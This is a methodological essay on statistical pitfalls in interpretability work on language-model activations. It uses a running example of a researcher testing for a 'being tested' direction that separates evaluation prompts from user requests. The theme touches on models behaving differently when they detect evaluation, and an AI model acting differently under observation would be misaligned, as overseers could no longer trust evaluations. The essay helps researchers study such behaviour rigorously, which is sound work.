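The count of tests should include every analysis that could have become the headline result, even those the researcher tried and dropped. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide from a large brain-imaging collaboration, recommends correcting for different measurements and hypotheses as well as locations in the brain. For model activations, the correction should cover layers, positions, directions, metrics such as projection and cosine similarity, ways of averaging over tokens, and sets of prompts. If the researcher tried two metrics and three sets of prompts on her 1,600 combinations, she ran 9,600 tests.

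The largest-statistic method extends easily to such a list. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, apply the same shuffle to every type of measurement, which lets them correct for all of them together. After each shuffle, the researcher would recompute both metrics on all her prompts and record the single largest value across both.

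Correcting for many tests requires a complete record of the analyses tried, which few people keep. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. No formula can correct for analyses they have forgotten, but a held-out test split can, because no earlier analysis can have used its data.

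### Circular analysis

A circular analysis uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. The mean gap over the researcher's 60 pairs has a standard error of about 0.10. If no layer had a real gap and the layers were independent, the largest of 32 gaps would average about 0.21, and an ordinary one-sided test at that layer would give a $p$ of about 0.02. The largest of 1,600 gaps would average about 0.35. Correlations between layers reduce these figures but do not remove the bias.

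Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the bias can be. Volunteers in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select brain locations that responded differently in at least two conditions, then trained a classifier on half the scanning runs and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy. The researchers got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

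They had separated the training and test runs, but only after using both to select locations. When they selected locations without the test runs, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that apparent effect had come from the circular analysis. Accuracy for the type of object had been inflated too, but it was still significant after falling to about 75%.

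Selecting a layer and testing it on the same data can produce false positives even if the selection is corrected for multiple tests. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly corrected for multiple tests, and then compared A with B on the same data. The second comparison was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations. A researcher would make the same mistake by choosing the layer where evaluation prompts differed most from neutral text and then reusing those evaluation prompts to compare evaluations with user requests. This choice favours layers where noise happened to raise the evaluation scores.

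Circular analysis was common in brain imaging. Of 134 brain-scan papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one instance. Kriegeskorte and colleagues do not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because some claims did not depend on the affected result and some distortions may have been small.

A test split solves this problem. Noise may still lead the researcher to choose a poor layer, but that noise cannot raise the gap on prompts she didn't use to choose it. She also runs only one test, so 0.05 is the right threshold. If she doesn't have enough data for a separate test split, she can use cross-validation, provided she chooses the layer again within each fold.

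She could also select sites by a quantity unrelated to the difference she wants to test, such as the average projection over both conditions. This is safe when both conditions have the same number of prompts but can fail when they don't. The smaller condition's average is noisier, so selecting sites with high overall averages favours those where noise raised that condition's average.

Choosing prompts can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who find no average change in neurons' activity after a manipulation, then split the neurons by initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some neurons were quiet at first only by chance, so a later measurement would be higher even without the manipulation. The same would happen to conversations selected for a low projection at the first turn.

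### Tokens are not independent observations

Corrections for multiple tests assume that each $p$-value is valid by itself. The most common mistake that makes a $p$-value invalid is counting tokens as independent observations, which is a form of pseudoreplication. The researcher's 12,000 tokens in each condition come from only 60 responses. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) reports pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected cases in another 36%.

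If any two tokens from the same response have a correlation of $\rho$ and each response has $k$ tokens, the variance of the overall mean is larger than for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho = 1 + 199 \times 0.3 = 60.7$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the 12,000 tokens carry as much information as $12{,}000/60.7 \approx 198$ independent ones, and the true standard error is $\sqrt{60.7} \approx 7.8$ times what a token-level test assumes. If the conditions did not differ, a token-level test on unpaired responses would still give a $p$ below 0.05 about 80% of the time. Even a strict correction for multiple tests offers little protection. A gap of 0.6 true standard errors is unremarkable ($p = 0.55$), but the token-level test would put it at 4.7 standard errors, with a $p$ of about 0.000003, which passes Bonferroni for 1,600 tests.

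Longer responses hardly increase the effective sample size. With 2,000 tokens per response, it would rise only from 198 to just under 200, because it can never exceed $60/\rho$. Doubling the number of prompts would double it. These figures assume that all pairs of tokens in a response are equally correlated, but nearby tokens are usually more alike than distant ones. The figures therefore indicate the rough size of the problem but aren't suitable for correcting a finished test.

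There are three good remedies:

- **Average over each response** and analyse the 60 averages. This loses no precision when responses are equally long, because the average of 200 tokens varies less than a single token does. The standard error is the same as for 198 independent tokens. With matched prompts, she analyses the 60 differences between averages.
- **Resample whole prompts.** To get a confidence interval, draw 60 pairs at random with replacement, keep all the tokens of each pair together, recompute the gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. Permutation tests need the same care. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that when successive brain scans of one person are correlated, researchers comparing groups can exchange labels between people but not between scans.
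- **Fit a mixed model**, which estimates the variation between pairs, responses and tokens separately:

$$s_{ijt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_j + u_i + r_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $s_{ijt}$ is the projection of token $t$ in pair $i$ and condition $j$, $c_j$ is 1 for evaluations and 0 for user requests, $u_i$ is the effect shared by the two responses in a pair, $r_{ij}$ is the effect shared by the tokens of one response, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the remainder. The gap is $\beta_1$. Leaving out $r_{ij}$ would repeat the original mistake. A mixed model is worth using when responses differ in length or when the claim concerns something that changes within a response, such as token position. Otherwise, averaging is simpler and less error-prone.

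The same reasoning applies to groups of prompts. If all 60 evaluation prompts open with the same sentence, the researcher has tested 60 tasks but only one opening. Her interval then applies only to new tasks that open with that sentence, and she can't estimate how the gap would vary with other openings.

### Knockoffs for feature selection

Sparse autoencoders make the multiple-testing problem worse because they produce tens of thousands of features, many of which will correlate with any label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), Enkhbayar tried to control the false discovery rate with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a fake counterpart.

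The features came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and the labels marked 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. This choice ignored the labels, so it was not circular. The procedure then had four steps:

1. Generate a knockoff of each feature. Together, the knockoffs correlate with one another and with the other real features as the originals do, but they are made without looking at the labels.
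2. Fit one logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.
4. Select the features with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

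A feature that adds no information about sentiment is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many uninformative ones lie above $t$. With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 of the 512 features. By the formula, at most 11 features had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or lower. The difference between 129 and 11 is the main evidence that many of the selected features carry information about sentiment.

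The strength of the evidence depends on the knockoffs. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real features. Sparse features are zero on most texts and positive on the rest, which a normal distribution cannot reproduce. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5.2% of sentences. If a regression can treat real features and knockoffs differently because their distributions have different shapes, a useless feature no longer has an even chance of a negative $W_j$, and the 10% limit may not hold. The paper's abstract states the normal approximation, but its introduction claims to control false discoveries without assuming normality. A good check would be to shuffle the sentiment labels and count how many features the method still selects.

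Two of the supporting figures are circular. Enkhbayar reports that the average $W$ of selected features was 5.4 times the average absolute $W$ of rejected ones, with a Cohen's $d$ of 1.79. But the method selected the features by their $W$, so a large difference was inevitable. Splitting normally distributed noise into its top quarter and the rest gives a $d$ of about 2.7 by the same calculation. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also circular, because it was measured on the training data.

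The paper concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. When two features both track the word "terrible", they can share the weight or one can take all of it, so a feature that predicts sentiment well by itself may not be selected. Enkhbayar also notes that selection shows an association with the labels, not a causal role in the model.

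The researcher can't use knockoffs on her current data to find features that distinguish evaluations from user requests. This version of the method needs more responses than features, and she has only 120 responses, which come in matched pairs. She would have to collect more prompts or cut the number of features to well below 120 without looking at the labels.

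## Measuring whether two directions are the same

Even if the researcher's "being tested" direction passes the checks so far, a colleague might object that it may just be the familiar refusal direction, since models often refuse requests during evaluations. To answer, she has to compare the two directions. She faces the same problem when she asks whether her direction recurs with other prompts, at another layer or in a later version of the model. Researchers usually report only the cosine similarity, but it means little until she knows how high it gets by chance and how high it could get for two estimates of the same direction.

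### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

To find the chance level, let $v$ point along the first coordinate and draw a unit vector $w$ at random. Their cosine is the first coordinate of $w$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $w$ add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$ and the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. At a width of 4,096, this is about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.05 looks significant, which makes isotropic random directions an easy null to beat.

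Real hidden states vary far more along some axes than others, and directions built from them inherit this unevenness. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, two unrelated directions with the same spread have cosines with a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

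When all coordinates have equal variance, the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the full 4,096. If $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, nine times the textbook value. A single coordinate with 1,000 times the variance of the others reduces $d_{\text{eff}}$ from 4,096 to about 26.

Venkatesh and Kurapath found about 60 dimensions with more than negligible variation at each of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This count is only a rough guide to $d_{\text{eff}}$, because it depends on a threshold and comes from 200 prompts, which cannot reveal more than 200 dimensions.

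### A band from unrelated concepts

The effective dimension depends on the site, the prompts and the recipe, so it is safer to measure the chance level than to calculate it:

1. Choose a few hundred concepts that have nothing to do with tests or refusal, such as cooking or sailing.
2. Build a direction for each, with the same recipe, site and number of prompts as the "being tested" direction.
3. Compute the cosine of each with the refusal direction and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

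The replication that prefilled responses in 14 open-weight models compared its cosines with the range found between unrelated concepts. Suppose the researcher's direction has a cosine of 0.21 with the refusal direction. That is 13 standard deviations from zero by the textbook value for random directions, but it is unremarkable if cosines between unrelated concepts range from −0.19 to 0.24.

An unremarkable cosine still does not show that her shift is separate from refusal. Let $r$ be the refusal direction, $c$ its cosine with her direction $v$, and $v_\perp$ the unit vector along the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $r$. Then

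$$\text{shift}_v = c \cdot \text{shift}_r + \sqrt{1-c^2} \cdot \text{shift}_{v_\perp}$$

If evaluation prompts move the hidden states by 2.0 along the refusal direction, the overlap accounts for $0.21 \times 2.0 = 0.42$ of her 0.6 gap. Most of the shift she measured would then come from the refusal direction, despite the low cosine. She should therefore also report the shift along $v_\perp$, which is only 0.18 here.

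### The ceiling set by noisy estimates

A low cosine can also come from noise. The researcher estimates each direction from a limited number of prompts, and two noisy estimates of the same direction can be far apart.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how far. They built directions for 1,036 concepts by having language models write pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite, and subtracting the average hidden states. They then built each direction twice from separate stories. The ranges cover three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters:

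| Stories on each side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between the two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not given | 0.994–0.995 |

Directions estimated from eight stories already classified well, but two estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A good AUROC is therefore not evidence that an estimate is precise enough to compare with another direction.

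The cosine between two independent estimates is the direction's reliability, $\rho$. In a high-dimensional space, the errors in two separate estimates are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. They lengthen the vectors without adding to the dot product, so

$$c_{\text{observed}} \approx c_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula for correlations. The square root is the highest cosine the researcher can expect, even if the two directions are identical.

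She can estimate the reliability by splitting her data. Suppose that she fits the "being tested" direction on 20 of her 40 pairs, fits it again on the other 20, and finds a cosine of 0.47 between the two. This is too low for the full set, because an average over half the data has twice the noise variance, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) explains for brain recordings. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

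$$\rho = \frac{2\rho_{\text{half}}}{1+\rho_{\text{half}}} = \frac{2 \times 0.47}{1.47} = 0.64$$

If the refusal direction also has a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling on the observed cosine is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.64} = 0.64$. An observed cosine of 0.64 then corresponds to a true cosine of $0.64/0.64 = 1$, so the two estimates may be of a single direction even though they seem only moderately similar. Without the Spearman-Brown step, the researcher would divide by 0.47 and get 1.36, which is impossible for a cosine. In practice, the researcher should average over many random splits.

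Given the cosines at eight stories, the general version of the formula predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. At 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994, perhaps because halves that large contain nearly the same mix of languages and genres.

Dividing by a small ceiling also magnifies any error. In one published claim, the cosine with refusal is 0.063. If both directions had a reliability of only 0.1, the estimated true cosine would be 0.63, but it would be so noisy as to be almost useless. The researcher should resample her pairs, repeat the whole calculation and report an interval.

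Noise also affects tests of whether two directions are opposites, because the cosine between opposite directions is expected to be −1 only without noise and closer to zero with it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether hidden states move one way when a missed case of diabetes becomes more costly and the opposite way when a false alarm does. A direction fitted to changes in one cost did not reverse for the other.

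Reliability also differs from agreement between individual pairs, so a direction can be highly reproducible and still describe most single prompts badly. If the differences within single pairs have an average cosine of only 0.05 with one another, 40 pairs still give a reliability of about 0.68, and 1,000 pairs give 0.98. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the individual differences align with their average.

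### Similarity that comes from shared data

The ceiling formula assumes that the two estimates have independent errors. If the researcher builds both directions from the same prompts, the estimates share errors, which can raise their cosine. The directions can also share features unrelated to either concept.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compared emotion directions in a speech model, built from recordings of ten speakers. When every direction used all ten speakers, roughly a third of the similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. The study therefore built each direction from half the speakers and compared it with directions built from the other half. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between "angry" and "surprise". The two "happy" directions had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between "happy" and "surprise". The cosine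 between the two "sad" directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and its closest other emotion. Steering failed to produce the intended emotion when these margins were small.

This is a good design for text too. The researcher can split her tasks in half and estimate both the "being tested" direction and the refusal direction on each half. She can then compare the cosine between the "being tested" direction from one half and the refusal direction from the other with the cosine between each direction's own two estimates. All the estimates use the same amount of data, so she doesn't need the Spearman-Brown formula. She should also use different wordings in each half. If the word "evaluation" appears in both, a direction that represents only that word will look highly reliable.

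Subtracting a common baseline also creates similarity. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had models write a heading before each step, such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". For each of the three tools, they subtracted the average hidden state at the tool's heading from the average at "Reasoning". The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 across five models.

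If the tools had nothing in common and all four averages were equally far apart, "reasoning" and any two tools would form an equilateral triangle. The directions from "reasoning" to the two tools would then be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. The reported values fall both above and below 0.5. They are weak evidence that the tools share a representation, and the higher values are also weak evidence that the tools have distinct representations. The researcher would create the same problem by subtracting one set of neutral prompts from both her evaluation prompts and her refusal prompts.

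### Other ways to measure similarity

| Measure | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine after centring | All the vectors share a large common part | Changes nothing for mean differences, where the common part has already cancelled |
| Cosine after whitening | A few axes with high variance dominate | Magnifies noise on axes that barely vary |
| Causal inner product | The claim concerns the model's choice of words | Follows from the output only at the final layer |
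| Principal angles | The property needs several directions | Chance similarity rises with the number of directions |

**Centring** means subtracting the average hidden state before computing the cosine. It matters when a researcher compares a hidden state with a direction, or two hidden states with each other.

**Whitening** rescales the space so that hidden states vary equally along every axis. Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. In general, whitening multiplies each vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states.

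Estimating $\Sigma$ takes many more hidden states than the model has dimensions. If a researcher whitens only 1,000 hidden states of width 4,096, every pair will have a cosine of about −0.001, whatever the texts were about. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a similar objection, that whitening can make concepts perpendicular, so perpendicularity is weak evidence of what a model learned. The band and the ceiling both need recomputing after whitening.

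Yao and colleagues also warn against comparing a probe's weights with a difference in means. Stretching an axis increases the difference along it, but the probe's weight has to shrink to give the same output. In the example above, let $(10, 1)$ be the difference in means. A probe that accounts for the spread divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives $(0.1, 1)$. The cosine between the two is 0.20, although both came from the same data and represent the same property. The researcher should build both directions using the same method.

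The **causal inner product**, proposed by Kiho Park and colleagues, starts from the model's output. A model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final hidden state $\lambda$ with an output vector $\gamma$ for that token. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma) = \lambda \cdot \gamma$$

Stretching the hidden states and applying the inverse stretch to the output vectors leaves every score the same, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, but it changes the cosines between hidden states. Park and colleagues choose the stretch that makes concepts that can vary freely, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the matrix applied to the output vectors as $A = \Sigma_\gamma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is their covariance.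 Two hidden-state directions $v$ and $w$ then have the inner product $v^{\top}\Sigma_\gamma w$. Using this inner product at layer 20 assumes that the remaining layers preserve the same geometry, which the researcher would have to test.

**Principal angles** compare subspaces, which matters when a property needs several directions. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top}V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have cosines of 1 and 0. The largest cosine can be misleading because it comes from the best-matching pair of vectors, one from each subspace. For random five-dimensional subspaces, the largest cosine is about 0.06 in 4,096 dimensions, but about 0.5 if the effective dimension is 50.

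### Directions from different layers and models

Two layers of one model write to the same residual stream, so the cosine between their directions is defined, but it may be low because later layers have moved the information elsewhere. Projecting the hidden states at layer 24 onto the layer-20 direction directly tests whether that direction still separates new prompts.

Separately trained models have no common coordinates. If their widths differ, the cosine is undefined, and if the widths match, coordinate 1,207 in one model still has no relation to coordinate 1,207 in the other. A comparison needs a fitted map:

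1. Run the same texts through both models and record the hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$.
2. Fit a matrix $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert W h_{A,i} - h_{B,i} \rVert^2$ after centring both sets, on texts unrelated to the property.
3. Check the fit on new texts.
4. Compute the cosine between $W v_A$ and $v_B$, and compare it with the cosines for mapped directions of unrelated concepts.

The number of texts used to fit a linear map between two models' hidden states has to be much larger than the number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that, with no more texts than dimensions, an unrestricted linear map can make almost any two sets of hidden states match. Refitting the map on mismatched texts shows how much of the fit comes from this flexibility. A simpler method, which needs no map, is to run the same new texts through both models, project each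 model's hidden states onto its own direction, and correlate the two lists of projections.

### Similar geometry and similar effects

Even a very high cosine does not show that one model can use another's hidden states. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. After scaling to unit length, the mapped states had an average cosine of 0.974 with the larger model's own states. They then inserted the mapped states while the larger model answered 396 questions that required combining several facts:

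| Edit to the larger model | Responses containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own states, reinserted | 8.8% |
| Mapped states added at low strength | 9.3% |
| Mapped states in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped states from the wrong questions | 0.5% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |

The gain from adding the mapped states was within the noise (95% interval −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points). The error at a cosine of 0.974 is also larger than it seems, because the perpendicular part is $\sqrt{1-0.974^2} \approx 0.23$ of the vector's length. The larger model's states had an average length of about 69, so a rescaled mapped state was off by about 16, which may be more than the difference between the states for two different questions.

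The study is better evidence that replacement does damage than that the mapped states carry nothing useful. The sender was the smaller model and received the same prompt, so its states may have contained no additional useful information. Performance was almost equally bad with states from the right and wrong questions, which suggests that replacement disrupted the computation before the states' content could matter. Zhang and Xin also report no cosine similarity for mismatched questions, so some of the 0.974 similarity may reflect what all hidden states have in common.

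Conversely, whether two vectors with a low cosine have similar effects depends on how researchers measure the effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared pairs of vectors for five traits, including sentiment, in two models. No cosine exceeded 0.32, and trait scores differed by a $d$ of at most about 0.25. They also tested adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector. This hardly changed the trait scores, but in Qwen2.5-3B it moved the model's output scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector itself had. The two edits therefore affected the model differently, even though the texts were about equally formal or polite.

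The direction that best detects a state may be a poor one for changing it. Chen and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-70B use less code by steering it along different directions of equal length. A probe separated "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but when they steered along its direction, the model still made 1.24 tool calls per question. The difference in means separated the headings less well (AUROC 0.945), but steering along it reduced tool calls to 0.24 per question, compared with 1.68 for a random direction.

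Perpendicular directions can also affect each other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that erasing one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

A language model may have more than one kind of refusal to compare a direction with. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that come from safety training and refusals that follow an instruction to decline everything. One direction was enough to control the safety refusals, and several methods of building it worked about equally well. Even five directions did not reliably control the instructed refusals, and erasing the safety-refusal directions did little to suppress them. So if the researcher's "being tested" direction has a low cosine similarity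 with a direction built from harmful requests, it could still represent declining in general.

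## Telling a switch between regimes from gradual drift

The researcher concluded that her model "enters a distinct internal state", which implies a switch. Even if her direction is real and separate from refusal, the activations' projection onto it could climb slowly and fall back as soon as the prompt changes. Climate scientists have debated the same question about ocean records. Overland, Percival and Mofjeld (2006) distinguish two meanings of "regime" in *Regime Shifts and Red Noise in the North Pacific*. In the formal meaning, a system has several stable states and moves rapidly between them. In the looser meaning, the system has different average levels in different periods, which random fluctuations can produce without any stable states.

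A claim that a model switches needs the formal meaning. For hidden states, it amounts to four conditions:

- The hidden states form two separate clusters, with few in between.
- The move from one cluster to the other is abrupt, taking a few tokens and not the whole response.
- The model stays in the new cluster after the trigger is gone.
- The same input gets a different response in each regime.

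A difference in means establishes none of these. Two bell curves of equal width and weight merge into a single hump unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart, and the researcher's means are only 0.6 standard deviations apart. She averaged over whole responses, so she can't tell when the projection rose. The opening sentence stayed in the context throughout, so she didn't test whether the change persists without it. She compared only the projections, not the answers.

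### Two clusters or one

The usual test for clusters fits one bell curve to the data, then a mixture of two, and compares the log-likelihoods $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$:

$$\text{LR} = 2(\ell_2 - \ell_1)$$

Two curves always fit at least as well as one, so the question is how large LR gets by chance. The standard chi-squared tables do not apply. If the data really come from one curve, the second can have zero weight and any mean at all, and this lack of identifiability breaks the usual theory, as *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) explains. Geoffrey McLachlan proposed simulating the distribution instead. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) sets out the steps:

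1. Fit both models to the real data, with one value per response, and compute LR.
2. Simulate a dataset of the same size from the fitted single curve.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and record LR.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The $p$-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

A small $p$ shows that one bell curve fits the data badly, but it doesn't establish that there are two clusters, because two curves also fit a single lopsided hump better than one curve does. The researcher should check that the fitted density dips between the two means.

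Her choice of prompts can create clusters too. If she uses only prompts with strong cues or none, she may find two groups because she tested nothing in between. She should add ambiguous openings, such as "Someone may look at this answer later". These prompts should give projections near one of the two original levels if the model switches, and halfway between them if it drifts. With a gap of only 0.6 standard deviations, the two patterns look almost alike, so her current measurement is too noisy for this test.

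### A change-point example

A change-point method cuts a series into segments and gives each its own mean. Extra breaks always improve the fit, so the method charges a penalty for each one and picks the description with the lowest total cost:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{RSS}}{\sigma^2} + \beta m$$

Here RSS is the sum of squared distances from the segment means, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $m$ is the number of breaks. A common penalty for $n$ observations is $\beta = 2\ln n$, which is $\ln n$ for the break's size plus $\ln n$ for its location.

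Suppose that the researcher takes one 200-token response and averages the projection over blocks of 20 tokens. The ten values are 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.3, 2.7, 3.1, 3.3, 3.2, 3.0 and 3.4. Block averages in her control responses have a variance of 0.025. She also fits a straight line, which adds one number, the slope, and so costs $\ln 10 = 2.3$:

| Description | RSS | Cost if blocks are independent | Cost if neighbours correlate at 0.5 |
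|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.425 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| One break, after block 5 | 0.200 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Two breaks, best placement | 0.150 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| Straight line | 0.365 | 16.9 | 7.2 |

With independent blocks, the model with one break scores best, but a straight line improves on the constant model by nearly as much. Comparing a break only with "no change" would therefore lead researchers to count gradual drift as a switch.

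The last column allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to resemble each other. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) explains that positively correlated noise often looks like a change by chance, because it multiplies the variance of a long sum by a factor $c$. If the correlation is $\phi$ between neighbours and fades geometrically with distance, $c = (1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, which is 3 at $\phi = 0.5$. Dividing the fit term by 3 leaves the break and the line tied. (The factor is only approximate for segments of five blocks.)

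Changepoint software that ignores drift and autocorrelated noise finds too many breaks. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and Fearnhead, 2020) presents a method that allows for both. It models drift as a random walk and reports a break only where a jump is too large to be likely under that walk, which is close to what a researcher needs to tell a switch from drift. However, in simulations with independent noise, *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) found that wrongly assuming even moderate autocorrelation reduced the detection of small changes almost to zero.

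Change-point methods can also serve as alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a made-up passage as a change-point and studies how many tokens pass before a detector reacts. Such a detector can be useful even if the underlying change is gradual, so its success is not evidence of two regimes.

### Nulls for a series of tokens

To find out how strong a break can appear by chance, the researcher can run the whole search on scrambled versions of the series, called surrogates. The simplest surrogate is made by shuffling the tokens. According to *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), it tests the hypothesis that every value is an independent draw from one distribution. Hidden states never satisfy this hypothesis, so rejecting it is little evidence of a break.

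If a projection has no break but neighbouring tokens correlate at 0.8, the difference between the average of the first 100 tokens and that of the last 100 has a standard error of about 0.41 standard deviations. Shuffling the tokens destroys the correlation and reduces the standard error to 0.14. A shuffle test would therefore give a difference of 0.4 standard deviations a $p$ of about 0.005, even though a difference at least that large occurs by chance about a third of the time ($p \approx 0.33$).

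*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar a layer's activations are at two tokens a given distance apart. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity faded more slowly with distance in deeper layers. The paper attributes this to features for abstract content, which stay active over longer stretches of text, and removing the most persistent features did reduce the similarity. A token shuffle will therefore exaggerate breaks more at layer 28 than at layer 4, which could make regimes seem to emerge late in the network.

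Two other surrogates keep much more of the correlation. A block shuffle cuts the series into stretches, say of 20 tokens, and reorders them. It preserves correlation within each stretch, so the stretches need to be longer than the correlation lasts. Phase randomisation keeps the correlation at every distance. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) describes the procedure:

1. Use a Fourier transform to split the series into waves of different frequencies.
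2. Keep the strength of each wave but randomise its phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts.
3. Add the waves together again.
4. Replace the largest result with the largest original value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, so that the surrogate contains exactly the original values.

A surrogate can also preserve too much of the original series. The small-shuffle method in *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) moves values only a short way along the series, to keep a slow trend intact. It would also keep a step intact, so it cannot serve as a null for a break. Phase randomisation has a milder form of this problem. A real step adds strong slow waves to the series, which appear in the surrogates as large slow swings and can hide the switch. The researcher can avoid this by making surrogates from her control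 responses, where she claims no switch.

For whole hidden states, *Priors in Time* (2025) uses a surrogate made from a table of similarities between every pair of tokens, replacing each entry with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. A switch halfway through a response would appear in the original table as two square blocks of high similarity, one among the early tokens and one among the late tokens. The averaging removes these blocks but keeps the general decline in similarity with distance.

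None of these surrogates accounts for ordinary changes in the text. The projection may jump just because the response moves from working through a problem to giving the final answer.

### Removing the trigger and repeating a question

A language model has access to its whole context at every token, so a trigger can be "gone" in three different ways:

- A later message withdraws it, for instance by explaining that the task is an ordinary request. The original words are still in the context.
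- The researcher deletes the opening sentence and reruns the model on what remains, including the responses it wrote. Only that text can now sustain the state. If the text is the same in both conditions, the inputs are identical and the gap is zero by construction.
- She keeps the hidden states that the model computed while the sentence was present, but blocks attention to the sentence itself. Later tokens can then carry the state even if their text does not show it.

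The third test comes closest to what people mean by a persistent internal state. If the gap disappears under all three tests, the projection was tracking the prompt.

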